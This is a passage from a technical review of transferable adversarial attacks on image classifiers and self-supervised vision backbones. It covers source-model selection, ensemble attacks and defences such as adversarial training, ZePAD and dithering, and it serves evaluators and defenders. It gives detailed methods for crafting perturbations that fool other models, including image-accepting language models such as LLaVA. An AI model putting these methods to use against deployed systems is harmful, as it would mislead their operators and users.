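| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

BFA disturbs intermediate features, MEF looks for changes that still work when the pixels vary slightly, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed copies of the image. Under the common protocol, OPS seems to defeat most of its targets. At 4/255 it fooled about one image in seven, and it almost never succeeded when it also had to produce a chosen answer. Under this strictest protocol it still succeeded on 95% of images on the source model, so it found changes that worked there but rarely transferred to other models. BFA's low score for chosen answers at 16/255 is harder to interpret, because that attack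 succeeded on only 27% of images even on its source model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that large changes can damage the picture itself, so many models fail even without a shared weakness. That is probably part of the explanation, but PGD had the same budget of 16/255 and succeeded on only 6.2% of images. The more specialised attacks must therefore produce changes more harmful than an arbitrary change of the same size. A developer whose users never look at the images may also care little why the system failed, in which case 16/255 is a legitimate test of the product, though a poor measure of how similar two backbones are.

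The search method can matter as much as the budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews over a hundred attacks and compares them under common settings, usually with a ResNet-50 as the source and with a budget of 16/255. It reports an average success rate of 27.7% for a basic many-step attack, but this includes the source model, which the attack fooled 99.6% of the time. Without the source, the average is 21.7%, compared with 90.4% for OPS.

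Even these corrected averages probably include ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark counts every wrong label, whether or not the attack caused it. The gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on one target, an adversarially trained classifier, and between 36.5% and 95.3% on an ordinary VGG-16. The range is most likely narrower on the adversarially trained classifier because it mislabels nearly 40% of the images without any attack.

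Requiring one chosen answer also lowered success rates in this benchmark, but by very different amounts. Against a ViT, the success rate of an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image fell from 54.3% to 4.4%. For an attack that learns which image transformations to use, it fell only from 63.2% to 41.5%. The benchmark allowed 300 steps for a chosen answer, whereas Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten for their classifier tests. Their near-zero rates may therefore partly reflect a short search, and do not show that targeted transfer is impossible.

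The starting image also affects how hard it is to get a chosen label. Inkawhich and colleagues started with random noise, which contains no real object to hide, and used two CLIP models to make it resemble a chosen class. A third CLIP model gave the chosen label to 77.8% of these images in the pet-breed task and 94.0% in a task with 20 ImageNet classes. Such results are a serious weakness in a system that should reject meaningless images, but they aren't evidence that an attacker could relabel a photograph as easily.

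Resizing an image after an attack can destroy the adversarial perturbation, but random resizing during the search for that perturbation can help it transfer to other models. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adding random resizing and padding to an attack with momentum raised the average transfer rate, excluding the source model, from 33.1% to 45.6%. The benchmark resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels before the attack, so its results apply to targets that receive the attacked pixels unchanged. An evaluator should therefore save attacked images at the size a user would upload, so that the test includes any resizing by the target.

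An attack can seem to transfer less on an easy dataset than it would on a harder one, because a change has to move an image further to confuse a church with a parachute than to confuse two similar dogs. Inkawhich and colleagues used the same CLIP model as the source for four tasks and averaged the accuracy of the other CLIP models after the attack. The average was 5.5% on food photographs and 16.4% on pet breeds, compared with 26.6% on 100 ImageNet classes and 39.8% on 20 ImageNet classes. Differences in accuracy before the attack may explain some of this gap. Pulfer and colleagues tested classification on ten easy ImageNet classes, which is another reason to expect more transfer in a system that makes finer distinctions.

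Two studies can also produce different results under protocols that look the same. At 16/255, OPS fooled a ViT on 90.6% of images in the February benchmark and 65.0% in the July study, both with a ResNet-50 as the source. The July study excluded images that any model misclassified before the attack, and the weights behind the same model names may differ as well. The benchmark recommends using the current default weights for the ResNet family, which are more robust than the older ones. A report that names only the architecture omits information needed to reproduce the result.

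### What an evaluator should report

The main result should be the percentage of initially correct answers that the attack changed, reported with the budget, the search method and the number of images. The evaluator should decide in advance whether any wrong answer counts as a successful attack or only a particular harmful one. If both kinds of error could cause harm, the report should give both rates.

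Evaluations should also report the result for each target alongside the average. At 4/255, OPS fooled the targets on 14.3% of images on average, but the rate was 21.8% for ConvNeXt-B, 13.0% for Swin-B and 8.2% for ViT-B. With 500 images, sampling error is roughly two to four percentage points for each rate, so the difference between the highest and lowest is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who tests one finished system can't measure this spread, but can repeat the attack on several public backbones to see whether the result is typical.

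It helps to report the success rate of a direct attack on the target alongside that of a transferred attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested question-answering systems whose visual encoders had been trained to resist attacks. An attack computed on one of these encoders, FARE, succeeded on 11.6% of questions when the system used another, SimCLIP. Attacking SimCLIP directly succeeded on 12.8%, so the transferred attack was about 91% as effective. The low rate came from the target's resistance, and hiding which encoder it used would have added almost no protection.

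The last figure is a random-noise baseline, measured on the same images with the same preprocessing. For an invisible change, the baseline can shift each colour value up or down at random by the full budget. For a patch, it is a random pattern of the same size in the same place. If the attack changes 15% of answers and the noise changes 12%, the system handles noisy images poorly, and there is little evidence that the attack transfers.

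## Choosing the source models for a transfer test

A poorly chosen source model can make a weak system look safe in a transfer test. Published comparisons support using several different source models rather than searching for one ideal model. Self-supervised backbones are worth including, but they are not reliably better sources than ordinary supervised networks.

### How much the source matters

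In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon used 48 ImageNet classifiers as both sources and targets, which makes 2,304 pairs. They took only the direction of the change to the image from the source, then enlarged the change until the target's label flipped, rather than comparing success rates at a fixed size of change. A source is good if its direction flips the label with only a small change.

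Maho and colleagues compared that size with the sizes needed by two attacks on the target itself. One is a white-box attack, and the other is a black-box attack that sees only the target's labels and makes 2,000 queries. With d for the size of the change, summed over the test images, the score of a source is

T = [ d(black-box) − d(transfer) ] / [ d(black-box) − d(white-box) ]

A score of 1 means the transferred attack is as good as the white-box attack, and 0 means it is as good as the black-box attack. On one target, a small transformer called CoaT-Lite, the white-box attack fooled half the images with an average change of 0.19 levels out of 255, and the black-box attack needed 9.7. If those figures held for every image, a source model whose attack needed 5.9 levels would score 0.40, and one whose attack needed 15 would score −0.56.

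For CoaT-Lite, a source picked at random had nearly a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack. Across all targets, random sources had an average score of −0.16. A transferred attack with a negative score can still be useful because it needs far fewer queries than the black-box attack. But an evaluator who relies on one random source could easily miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find.

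The choice of source model can cause a large error. Fooling the classifier DPN92 with one photograph of a tram took an average change of 6.9 levels with the best source model, 33 with a random one and 129 with the worst. A test that allowed an average change of ten levels would have exposed the weakness with the best source model and missed it with the other two.

Sources with a similar design to the target usually did well, but there were exceptions. EfficientNet-B0 was a better source against the large MixNet than the medium MixNet was. A small distilled transformer, PiT, worked well against every target, while DPN68b was always a bad source.

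### Selecting a source with FiT

Maho and colleagues propose a selection score called FiT. It combines how closely a candidate source resembles the target with how well the candidate's attack on a particular image works on other models:

1. Send 200 ordinary images to the target and to every candidate. Compare the labels to get a similarity between 0 and 1 for each candidate.
2. Attack the test image on each candidate and keep the direction of the change.
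3. Enlarge each change until it fools each of the other candidates in turn, and average the sizes needed.
4. Divide the candidate's similarity by that average size, and choose the candidate with the highest result.
5. Apply the chosen change to the target, using a few more queries to find the smallest size that works.

Suppose candidate A has a similarity of 0.8 to the target, but its changes must reach 20 levels to fool the other candidates. Candidate B has a similarity of 0.6, and its changes must reach only 10 levels. A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.06, so FiT chooses B even though A is more similar to the target.

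Only the first and last steps involve the target model, and the 200 queries in the first step cover all test images. The table gives the average score T for different ways of choosing one or three source models. The attack is DI, which randomly resizes the image during the search.

| How the evaluator chooses | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.64 |
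| Size needed on other candidates only | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Similarity to the target only | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Random | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Most of FiT's benefit comes from testing the candidates against one another, which needs no queries to the target. The 200 queries raise the score only from 0.38 to 0.40. Ranking candidates by their ordinary success rate, without considering the size of the change, was no better than choosing at random.

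Three random sources did slightly better than one source chosen by FiT, so an evaluator with little time might do best to add sources before refining the choice. But more sources aren't always better, since against one small transformer, three sources chosen by FiT scored 0.56 and 20 random ones scored 0.47.

A well-chosen source model can't make up for a basic search method. When FiT chose the source, plain projected gradient descent scored −0.01, while DI scored 0.40. The best source also varied from image to image, so FiT repeats steps 2 to 4 for each one.

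All 48 models were ImageNet classifiers with the same 1,000 classes. To use FiT with self-supervised backbones, an evaluator would first have to train a head for the system's classes on each candidate. These experiments did not test how well the score ranks such candidates.

### Whether self-supervised sources are better

The strongest case for self-supervised sources comes from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. Their method, dSVA, trains a generator that produces a change for any image in a single pass. It trains the generator against two backbones at once, the original DINO and a masked autoencoder (MAE), because the first relies more on overall shape and the second on texture. The loss is

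L = λ · L(DINO) + (1 − λ) · L(MAE)

Each part is the cosine similarity between a backbone's features for the original image and for the changed one, with more weight on the patches that the class token attends to. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and the budget to 10/255, and trained the generator for one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They then attacked 12 classifiers that had not been used to train the generator.

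The table shows how often the attack fooled seven of them. The last column gives the best result from any attack computed on a supervised source, with the source in brackets.

| Target | DINO (%) | MAE (%) | Both (%) | Best supervised source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 92.5 (ResNet-152) |
| VGG-16 | 86.5 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 99.3 (VGG-19) |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 (DenseNet-169) |
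| Swin-B | 33.1 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 (ViT-B) |
| PiT-B | 35.0 | 33.6 | 50.5 | 59.7 (ViT-B) |
| Inception-v4 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 91.7 | 82.3 (ViT-B) |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.8 | 56.6 | 85.4 | 82.5 (ViT-B) |

Supervised sources still did best on the first five targets. For the three convolutional networks at the top, the best source was a larger model of the same family, so a similar design helped more than self-supervised features. On the other seven targets, dSVA with both backbones did best, though its lead on one was only 0.01 points.

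Using both DINO and MAE matters more than the absence of labels. dSVA's average fooling rate across all 12 targets was 65% with DINO alone, 66% with MAE alone and 79% with both. CDA, an older generator method, reached 76% with one supervised ViT-B, higher than dSVA with either backbone alone. The comparison doesn't include a generator trained on two supervised transformers, so part of dSVA's lead may come from having a second source model.

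Wu and colleagues answer this objection directly by running their method, dSVA, on a supervised ViT-B, where it did worse on every target than with DINO or MAE alone. This is good evidence that dSVA suits self-supervised backbones, but they also tuned the method to those backbones. The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of source model. With a supervised ViT-B as the source, BIA, another generator method, fooled the targets only 26% of the time, compared with 76% for CDA.

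Self-supervised sources look more valuable against adversarially trained targets. On six such classifiers, dSVA averaged 73% with both backbones, while CDA on the supervised ViT-B averaged 61%. DINO alone reached 63% and MAE alone only 46%, although MAE had done far better than DINO on the ordinary ResNet-50. An evaluator who used only one of them could badly misjudge one kind of target.

The experiments also suggest which part of a source model to attack when the target is a different network. Success generally rose with depth up to the penultimate layer, then fell at the last one, probably because the last layer is the most specialised for the pre-training task. Attacking DINO's keys and MAE's queries, the intermediate vectors that control attention, worked better than attacking a layer's full output. Wu and colleagues left out DINOv2 because its larger training set would have made the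 comparison unfair, so these results don't show how well DINOv2 or DINOv3 would work as a source.

In *Introducing Foundation Models as Surrogate Models*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) found that backbones with broad training tended to make worse sources, although they had expected these to be the best because they recognise more kinds of image. They attacked the features of nine networks with a single step at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on classifiers of pet breeds and cars. A supervised ViT-B had the highest average success rate, 8.5%. SimCLR reached 8.0%, slightly above the two supervised ResNets, but MAE reached only 6.4%, the two CLIP models 4.4% and 5.2%, and MoCo 3.2%.

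One proposed explanation is that CLIP clearly separates cats from dogs but places similar classes, such as two breeds, close together, so its features are a poor guide to the changes that would confuse them. Fine-tuning CLIP to widen those gaps raised the ResNet-50 version's result from 4.4% to 13.5%. For the 37 pet breeds, 687 labelled images were enough for the fine-tuning.

A single-step attack is a weak test, and with rates this low, a stronger attack could change the ranking. The improvement from fine-tuning is easier to trust because it agrees with the earlier result that a stand-in head works best when its training data match the target's task. An evaluator who owns the system can easily supply such data.

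### Why several sources work better than one

Two networks' gradients for the same image have very little in common. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.006 between the gradients of different classifiers. Averaging several gradients reinforces the small part they share, while the parts specific to each network largely cancel.

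If every pair of networks has a similarity of ρ and all gradients have the same length, the average of n gradients has a similarity to the gradient of a new, unseen network of

ρ √n / √( 1 + (n − 1) ρ )

When ρ is 0.006, alignment with the unknown target is 0.006 for one source, 0.012 for four and 0.025 for 20. Four sources double the alignment, but doubling it again takes about 18 in total. A source that shares nothing with the target only dilutes the average, which may be why Maho and colleagues' three selected models beat 20 random ones.

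Computing 20 gradients at every step takes a lot of compute. The Selective Ensemble Attack of Yang and colleagues instead draws four models at random from a pool of 20 at each of its ten steps. Because the search uses momentum, models from earlier steps still influence the result. On average, about 18 of the 20 models are used at least once.

Yang and colleagues combined this with eight search methods and attacked eight targets, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Average success was 82.4% with a fixed set of four models and 90.9% with four drawn afresh at each step, a gain of 8.5 percentage points for the same time and memory per step. Using all 20 models at every step raised success to 95.2% but took five times as much time and memory. The gain from rotation was 15.8 points with a simple momentum search and about three with the two strongest methods, so rotation helps most when the search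 method is basic.

A smaller experiment measured the effect of variety among the source models separately from the effect of how many are used at each step. With three fixed source models, the attack fooled four defended targets 30.8% of the time. Drawing three from a pool of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step added only 0.1 points.

All 20 models in the pool were convolutional networks, but rotating them with the momentum search still fooled a ViT-B on 77.3% of images, up from 54.7% with the fixed set. A large pool of one type can evidently compensate for a difference in architecture between source and target, at least at a perturbation budget as large as 16/255.

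### Many CLIP encoders at once

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, extended the idea to image encoders trained on captions. They searched for one universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that lowers the cosine similarity between the original and changed embeddings in many CLIP encoders. They tested it on nine encoders that weren't in the pool, over eight classification datasets. The percentage of the original accuracy that it removed rose with the size of the pool:

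| Encoders in the pool | Accuracy removed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 69.2 |
| 32 | 73.6 |
| 64 | 75.6 |

X-Transfer chooses encoders at each step by treating them like slot machines with unknown payouts. An encoder's selection score is

R + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

where R is a running average of the loss on that encoder, n the total number of selections so far and nᵢ the number of times the method has chosen this one. The first term favours encoders that the current change fails to fool, and the second favours encoders it has rarely tried.

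This rule matters less than the size of the pool. With 16 encoders, choosing at random removed 66.9% of the accuracy, only 2.3 points less than the rule did, while going from one encoder to 16 added more than 20 points. Attacking a single encoder per step was nearly as effective as attacking all 16 and reduced the computing time from 8 GPU-days to 0.3. Someone building a test can therefore start with random selection and put more effort into collecting varied models.

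The perturbation also affected language models that accept images, though less evenly. On a standard captioning test, the perturbation made with the pool of 64 source models cut BLIP2's score by 64.1% and LLaVA's by 29.6%, compared with 18.9% and 9.4% for the one made with a single source model. On one set of questions, MiniGPT-4's score fell slightly less with the pool of 64 than with the single source.

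Even within the CLIP family, Huang and colleagues found that attacks built on ResNet encoders transferred poorly to transformers, while attacks built on transformer encoders did transfer to ResNets. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) similarly found that ViT-B and Swin-T were better sources than convolutional models against two targets that use neither convolutions nor attention. If a test has room for only one source and the target's architecture is unknown, a transformer is probably the better choice.

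### Covering different kinds of weakness

The theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), by Zheng, Wu and colleagues explains what a good set has to achieve. It bounds the attack's expected failure on unknown targets, roughly, by

failure(targets) ≤ worst failure(sources, nearby images) + mismatch(targets, sources) / c + small terms

where c is a constant. The first term is small if the attack still works on the sources after a further slight change to the image. The second measures how differently the sources and targets respond to adversarial examples. An evaluator can't compute this mismatch when the targets are unknown, but can try to reduce it by choosing sources with different weaknesses.

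Zheng and colleagues divide models into four groups by architecture (convolutional or transformer-like) and training (ordinary or adversarial). They took five architectures that cover all four groups and saved 40 versions of each during further training, for 200 sources. With a budget of only 4/255, their attack averaged 46.2% success on 31 targets, and 43.6% without the part of the method that handles nearby images. A momentum attack on the five original models averaged 30.1%, which suggests that the extra versions helped, although the two attacks also ran for different numbers of steps.

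Attack success was 80.3% on ordinary convolutional targets and 42.6% on ordinary transformers, compared with 24.9% and 20.2% on the adversarially trained versions. Success differed more by training method than by architecture. It was lower on adversarially trained targets by 55 points for convolutional networks and 22 for transformers. It was lower on transformers than on convolutional networks by 38 points with ordinary training and 5 with adversarial training.

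Much of this pattern arises because adversarial training makes targets harder to fool. The low figures probably also include ordinary mistakes, because one adversarially trained ResNet-50 was wrong on about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks. The comparison is a good reason to include models with both kinds of training in a source set, but it isn't evidence about the difference between supervised and self-supervised pre-training.

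### Adversarially trained sources

*Defense That Attacks* reports that robust models make good sources, even though they are hard to fool themselves. For each of 36 architectures, the researchers paired the ordinary public weights with a version that had undergone a low-compute form of adversarial training. They computed attacks on small models from four families and tried them on larger models. The table gives the accuracy that the targets kept at a budget of 16/255, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

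| Source | Ordinary target (%) | Adversarially trained target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

A robust source lowered accuracy by six points more than an ordinary source did against ordinary targets, and by 35 points more against robust targets. An evaluator who tests a robust system only with ordinary sources could therefore greatly overestimate its protection. Robust sources were more effective whether the source and target were convolutional networks or transformers, with one small exception when both were transformers.

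Maho and colleagues point out that a source model can have a high success rate without being a good guide to the target's particular weaknesses. A robust source may need a large change before it gives a wrong answer, and a change that large can fool weaker models whatever its direction. *Defense That Attacks* used the same limit of 16/255 per pixel for all sources, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Gradients that keep the same sign from step to step push more pixels to the limit, so two sources can still produce different average changes.

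At smaller perturbation limits, a robust source model's advantage against ordinary targets can be too small to matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rarely fooled the ordinary version at a limit of 4/255. A robust source is therefore most useful when the target may also be robust, and tests that use one should report the average perturbation as well as the limit.

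### A source set for a suspected backbone

Suppose an evaluator has to test a product that sorts photographs of machine parts into 20 classes. The developer mentioned DINOv2 in a conference talk a year ago. The evaluator doesn't know the size of the model, whether the developer fine-tuned it, or whether a newer backbone has since replaced it. Six sources would cover the main possibilities:

| Source | Reason to include it |
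|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | It belongs to the suspected family, and its small size makes it cheap to run in a product. |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Attacks often fail to transfer between sizes of one family, so a single size isn't enough. |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | It is the natural replacement if the developer has upgraded. |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B | It covers the chance that the product uses a caption-trained backbone. |
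| MAE ViT-B | It relies on different features from DINO, and the two worked better together than alone. |
| Supervised ResNet-152 | It covers convolutional targets, which supervised convolutional sources fooled most often. |

The evaluator should spend the most computing time on the two DINOv2 models, because Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on a DINOv2 ViT-L did far more damage when the source was a smaller DINOv2 than when it was CLIP. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are included because developers are likely to use them, although none of the experiments above tested either one as a source. If the developer says the product was adversarially trained, the evaluator should add a seventh source that was too, such as a public adversarially trained XCiT-S.

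The evaluator first trains a linear head for the 20 classes on each source model, using the product's own training images if they are available. The evaluator then attacks about a hundred images on each source and tests the altered images on the other five. A source whose images fool none of the others is a candidate for replacement, except for the DINOv2 models, which should stay because they probably resemble the target.

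The tester then runs the attack on each source separately, followed by a combined run that draws three of the six sources at random at each step. Over 50 steps, each source would be used about 25 times. The sources' feature vectors have different lengths, so the combined attack has to average their losses, as X-Transfer does, rather than their features. Images of 224 × 224 pixels suit all the transformers here because their patch sizes, 14 and 16, both divide 224 exactly.

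Testing each source model separately helps explain a failure. If attack images made with the DINOv2 models change 80% of the product's answers and those made with the other models change 15%, the product very likely still uses a DINOv2 backbone, and replacing or fully fine-tuning it may help. If the images from each of the six models change about half the answers, the weakness is probably not specific to one family, and a different public backbone might do no better.

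The main figure should come from the most successful single run, because averaging in the weak source models would understate the risk. The evaluator can also count an attack on an image as successful if any of the seven runs fooled the target model, but that figure assumes an attacker who can submit up to seven versions of the same photograph and see the model's answer each time.

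## Defending a system built on a public backbone

A developer can harden the backbone's weights, combine several backbones, clean the image before the backbone receives it, or check the features it produces. Published versions of these defences all reduce the damage from attacks computed on the public backbone. There is much less evidence that they stop an attacker who knows the defence and targets the defended system, and some lost much of their benefit when tested against such attacks.

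### Adversarial training of the backbone

Adversarial training teaches a model on images that an attack has just altered to fool it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min(θ) average over (x, y) of [ max(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to the image, kept within the budget ε. The inner maximum is an attack, normally projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one, which is a heavy cost for a backbone trained on hundreds of millions of images.

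This objective needs the labels y. Versions without labels limit how far an attack can move the features, but that aim alone would reward collapse, because constant features never move. DeACL (2022) prevents this by using the original backbone f as a reference for the hardened copy f′:

L = d( f′(x), f(x) ) + 2 · d( f′(x + δ), f′(x) )

Here d is a distance based on cosine similarity. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to those from the original backbone, and the second keeps the features of attacked images close to those of clean images. DeACL fine-tunes an existing backbone, while earlier label-free methods such as RoCL (2020) train one from scratch.

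In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested whether this protection carries over from classification to other tasks. They hardened the original DINO ViT-B on ImageNet, froze it and trained a linear head for each task. The table gives results before and after hardening.

| Task | No attack | Feature attack | Attack through the head |
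|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| STL-10 accuracy (%) | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| PascalVOC segmentation score | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Cityscapes segmentation score | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Indoor depth error (lower is better) | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Hardening helped against feature attacks, the kind used in training, but did little against an attack through the real head. This is probably because a feature attack has to move the features a long way, while an attack through the head only has to move them slightly in the direction the head uses. The test also allowed a larger perturbation budget than training, 8/255 rather than 4/255.

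STL-10 was the partial exception. Its pictures come from ImageNet, the dataset used for hardening. Kowalczuk and colleagues think this match between datasets matters, because the original DeACL study trained, hardened and tested on CIFAR-10 and reported better results. Longer hardening is unlikely to help, since most of the improvement came in the first 10 of 100 passes through the data.

Some researchers aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's output. *REaaS* (2023) reports that the guarantee covers larger changes when the backbone is pre-trained specifically for certification than when it is hardened by adversarial training.

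### Hardening for one task, and its price

Later work hardened the backbone while fine-tuning it for the developer's own task. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) first tested simpler defenses on a traffic-sign classifier. After adversarial training of the head alone, two universal attacks computed on the public backbone still succeeded more than half the time on average. Pruning, which removes weights, made little difference until at least 60% of them were gone, and by then accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%.

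The Gen-AF defense has two stages. The first is adversarial training of the whole model, with a very small learning rate for the backbone so that it keeps what it learned in pre-training. An extra loss term keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between the clean originals. The second stage perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and records how much the loss on attacked images rises. It then freezes the layers that matter most for robustness and trains the others on clean images to recover accuracy.

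With backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack ranged from 65% for DINO to 87% for MoCo v3. Individual results varied far more, and Ban and Dong's first-layer attack left one model with 14% accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes. In these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on the original public backbone, not the hardened model.

The paper on a later defence, ZePAD, describes the price of Gen-AF as a fall in clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, in exchange for a rise in accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28%. On those figures, Gen-AF loses 13.3 points on each clean image and gains 26.7 on each attacked one. If p is the share of images that are attacked, average accuracy improves only when

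26.7 p > 13.3 (1 − p), or p > 33%

However, the quoted figures appear to mix two backbones. In Zhou and colleagues' results, 81.99% is for a SimCLR backbone pre-trained on CIFAR-10, while 68.69% and 62.28% are for one pre-trained on ImageNet. The ZePAD paper reports that, with no defence, the ImageNet backbone scores 66.1% on clean images and 46.2% under attack. Gen-AF therefore improved both numbers, so this comparison has no break-even point. The gains probably arose because fine-tuning also adapted the backbone to the task.

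In the same tables, TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.1% to 50.8% and raised accuracy under attack only from 46.2% to 50.7%. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 78% of images were attacked.

These break-even calculations also weight all mistakes equally. In factory inspection, accepting one deliberately disguised cracked part might do as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The 33% threshold would then fall to about 0.5%, and the 78% threshold to about 3.3%. A defence that seems not worth using when judged by average accuracy could therefore still be worthwhile.

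Partial protection helps less than it seems to when an attacker needs only one success. With the defence, accuracy under attack is 62.3%, so an attacker who submits five altered images has a 91% chance of causing at least one wrong answer, if the results are independent. Without the defence, the chance is 98%.

### Combining hardened and ordinary backbones

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes ZePAD, a defense that combines three backbones, each with its own head. Two are public backbones that were pre-trained with different methods and then adversarially fine-tuned. The developer trains the third from scratch on clean images from the task.

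The system weights each network's vote by its confidence. If m is the highest probability a network gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

c = m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

If an attacked image leaves the two hardened networks with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the clean-trained one with 0.5, their shares of the vote are 55%, 36% and 9%. This weighting relies on the clean-trained network being the most confident on ordinary images and losing that confidence under attack.

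Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on ResNet-18 backbones from 11 pre-training methods, one of which used labels. They computed the AdvEncoder attack on the public backbone at 10/255. The table gives averages over the 11 methods for backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10, without and with ZePAD.

| Task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 → 93.6 | 22.4 → 78.3 |
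| STL-10 | 82.6 → 82.5 | 52.0 → 73.1 |
| Ten kinds of animal | 88.5 → 98.1 | 54.2 → 88.5 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 → 94.5 | 17.2 → 74.9 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.1 → 73.4 | 33.2 → 62.5 |
| House numbers | 66.4 → 94.6 | 13.1 → 87.0 |

Clean accuracy rose most on tasks that differ from CIFAR-10, where a network trained on the task's own images can help most. ZePAD therefore avoids the usual loss of accuracy partly by running three networks instead of the undefended system's one.

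Extra networks also account for much of the robustness. In one test with a DINO backbone, accuracy under attack was 35.5% for the undefended system, 59.4% for three networks without adversarial training, and 74.7% for the full method. The voting formula matters less, since on CIFAR-10 it reached 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a plain average of the three networks.

A developer can harden the two public backbones once and reuse them for other tasks, but the protection is weaker than if they were hardened on data for the new task. On traffic signs, accuracy under attack was 55.0% after hardening on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% after hardening on traffic signs.

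ZePAD's "white-box" test is not fully white-box, because the attacker knows both public backbones but doesn't have their hardened weights, the heads or the third network. The attacks are therefore still transfer attacks, some of which ordinary full fine-tuning also stops. Average accuracy under attack was 80.1% on CIFAR-10 but 52.4% on the 20 ImageNet classes, where one pair of backbones kept only 30.8%. A developer needs the result of running PGD through all three networks and the vote, which is feasible because every part of ZePAD has a gradient.

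### How a defence can look safer than it is

An attack can fail because the system is robust, or because the attack's search misses a harmful change that exists. Rounding is a simple way to cause the second kind of failure. If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of 0, 127.5 and 255, moving a pixel from 100 to 103 doesn't affect the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow even when a harmful change exists.

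Randomizing the input interferes with the attacker's search in another way. If the system shifts each image by a random number of pixels, an attack computed for one shift may fail at another. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random shifts. Someone who can submit the same image repeatedly may not need to. If an altered image fools the system 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

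Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They found it in seven of nine recent defences and broke six of those completely. The following checks can reveal it:

1. **Attack the undefended system with the same code.** Its accuracy should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
2. **Compare one step with many.** Extra steps and random restarts should do at least as much damage.
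3. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** A system that still scores well when the attacker can change almost anything is blocking the search.
4. **Compare attackers with different knowledge.** An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one.
5. **Attack through the complete defence.** This means using exact gradients where they exist, averaging over random choices, and replacing any step that blocks the gradient with an approximation.

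A common approximation for rounding is the straight-through estimator. The attack rounds the image as the defence does, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged.

### Cleaning the image before a frozen backbone

*Dithering Defense* tests an old printing technique as protection for frozen backbones. Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it hasn't yet processed. With three levels, it rounds a value of 100 up to 127.5 and darkens those neighbours by a total of 27.5. This preserves average brightness but disrupts the precise pattern of a small adversarial perturbation.

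The table shows classification accuracy for the running example at a budget of 3/255. SIA is an attack designed to survive preprocessing by averaging gradients over copies of the image with randomly altered blocks. In the last column, the attacker also knows about the dithering and uses a straight-through estimator.

| Defence | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | SIA (%) | Informed SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
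| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | not given |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 | not given |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 94.2 | 78.4 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |

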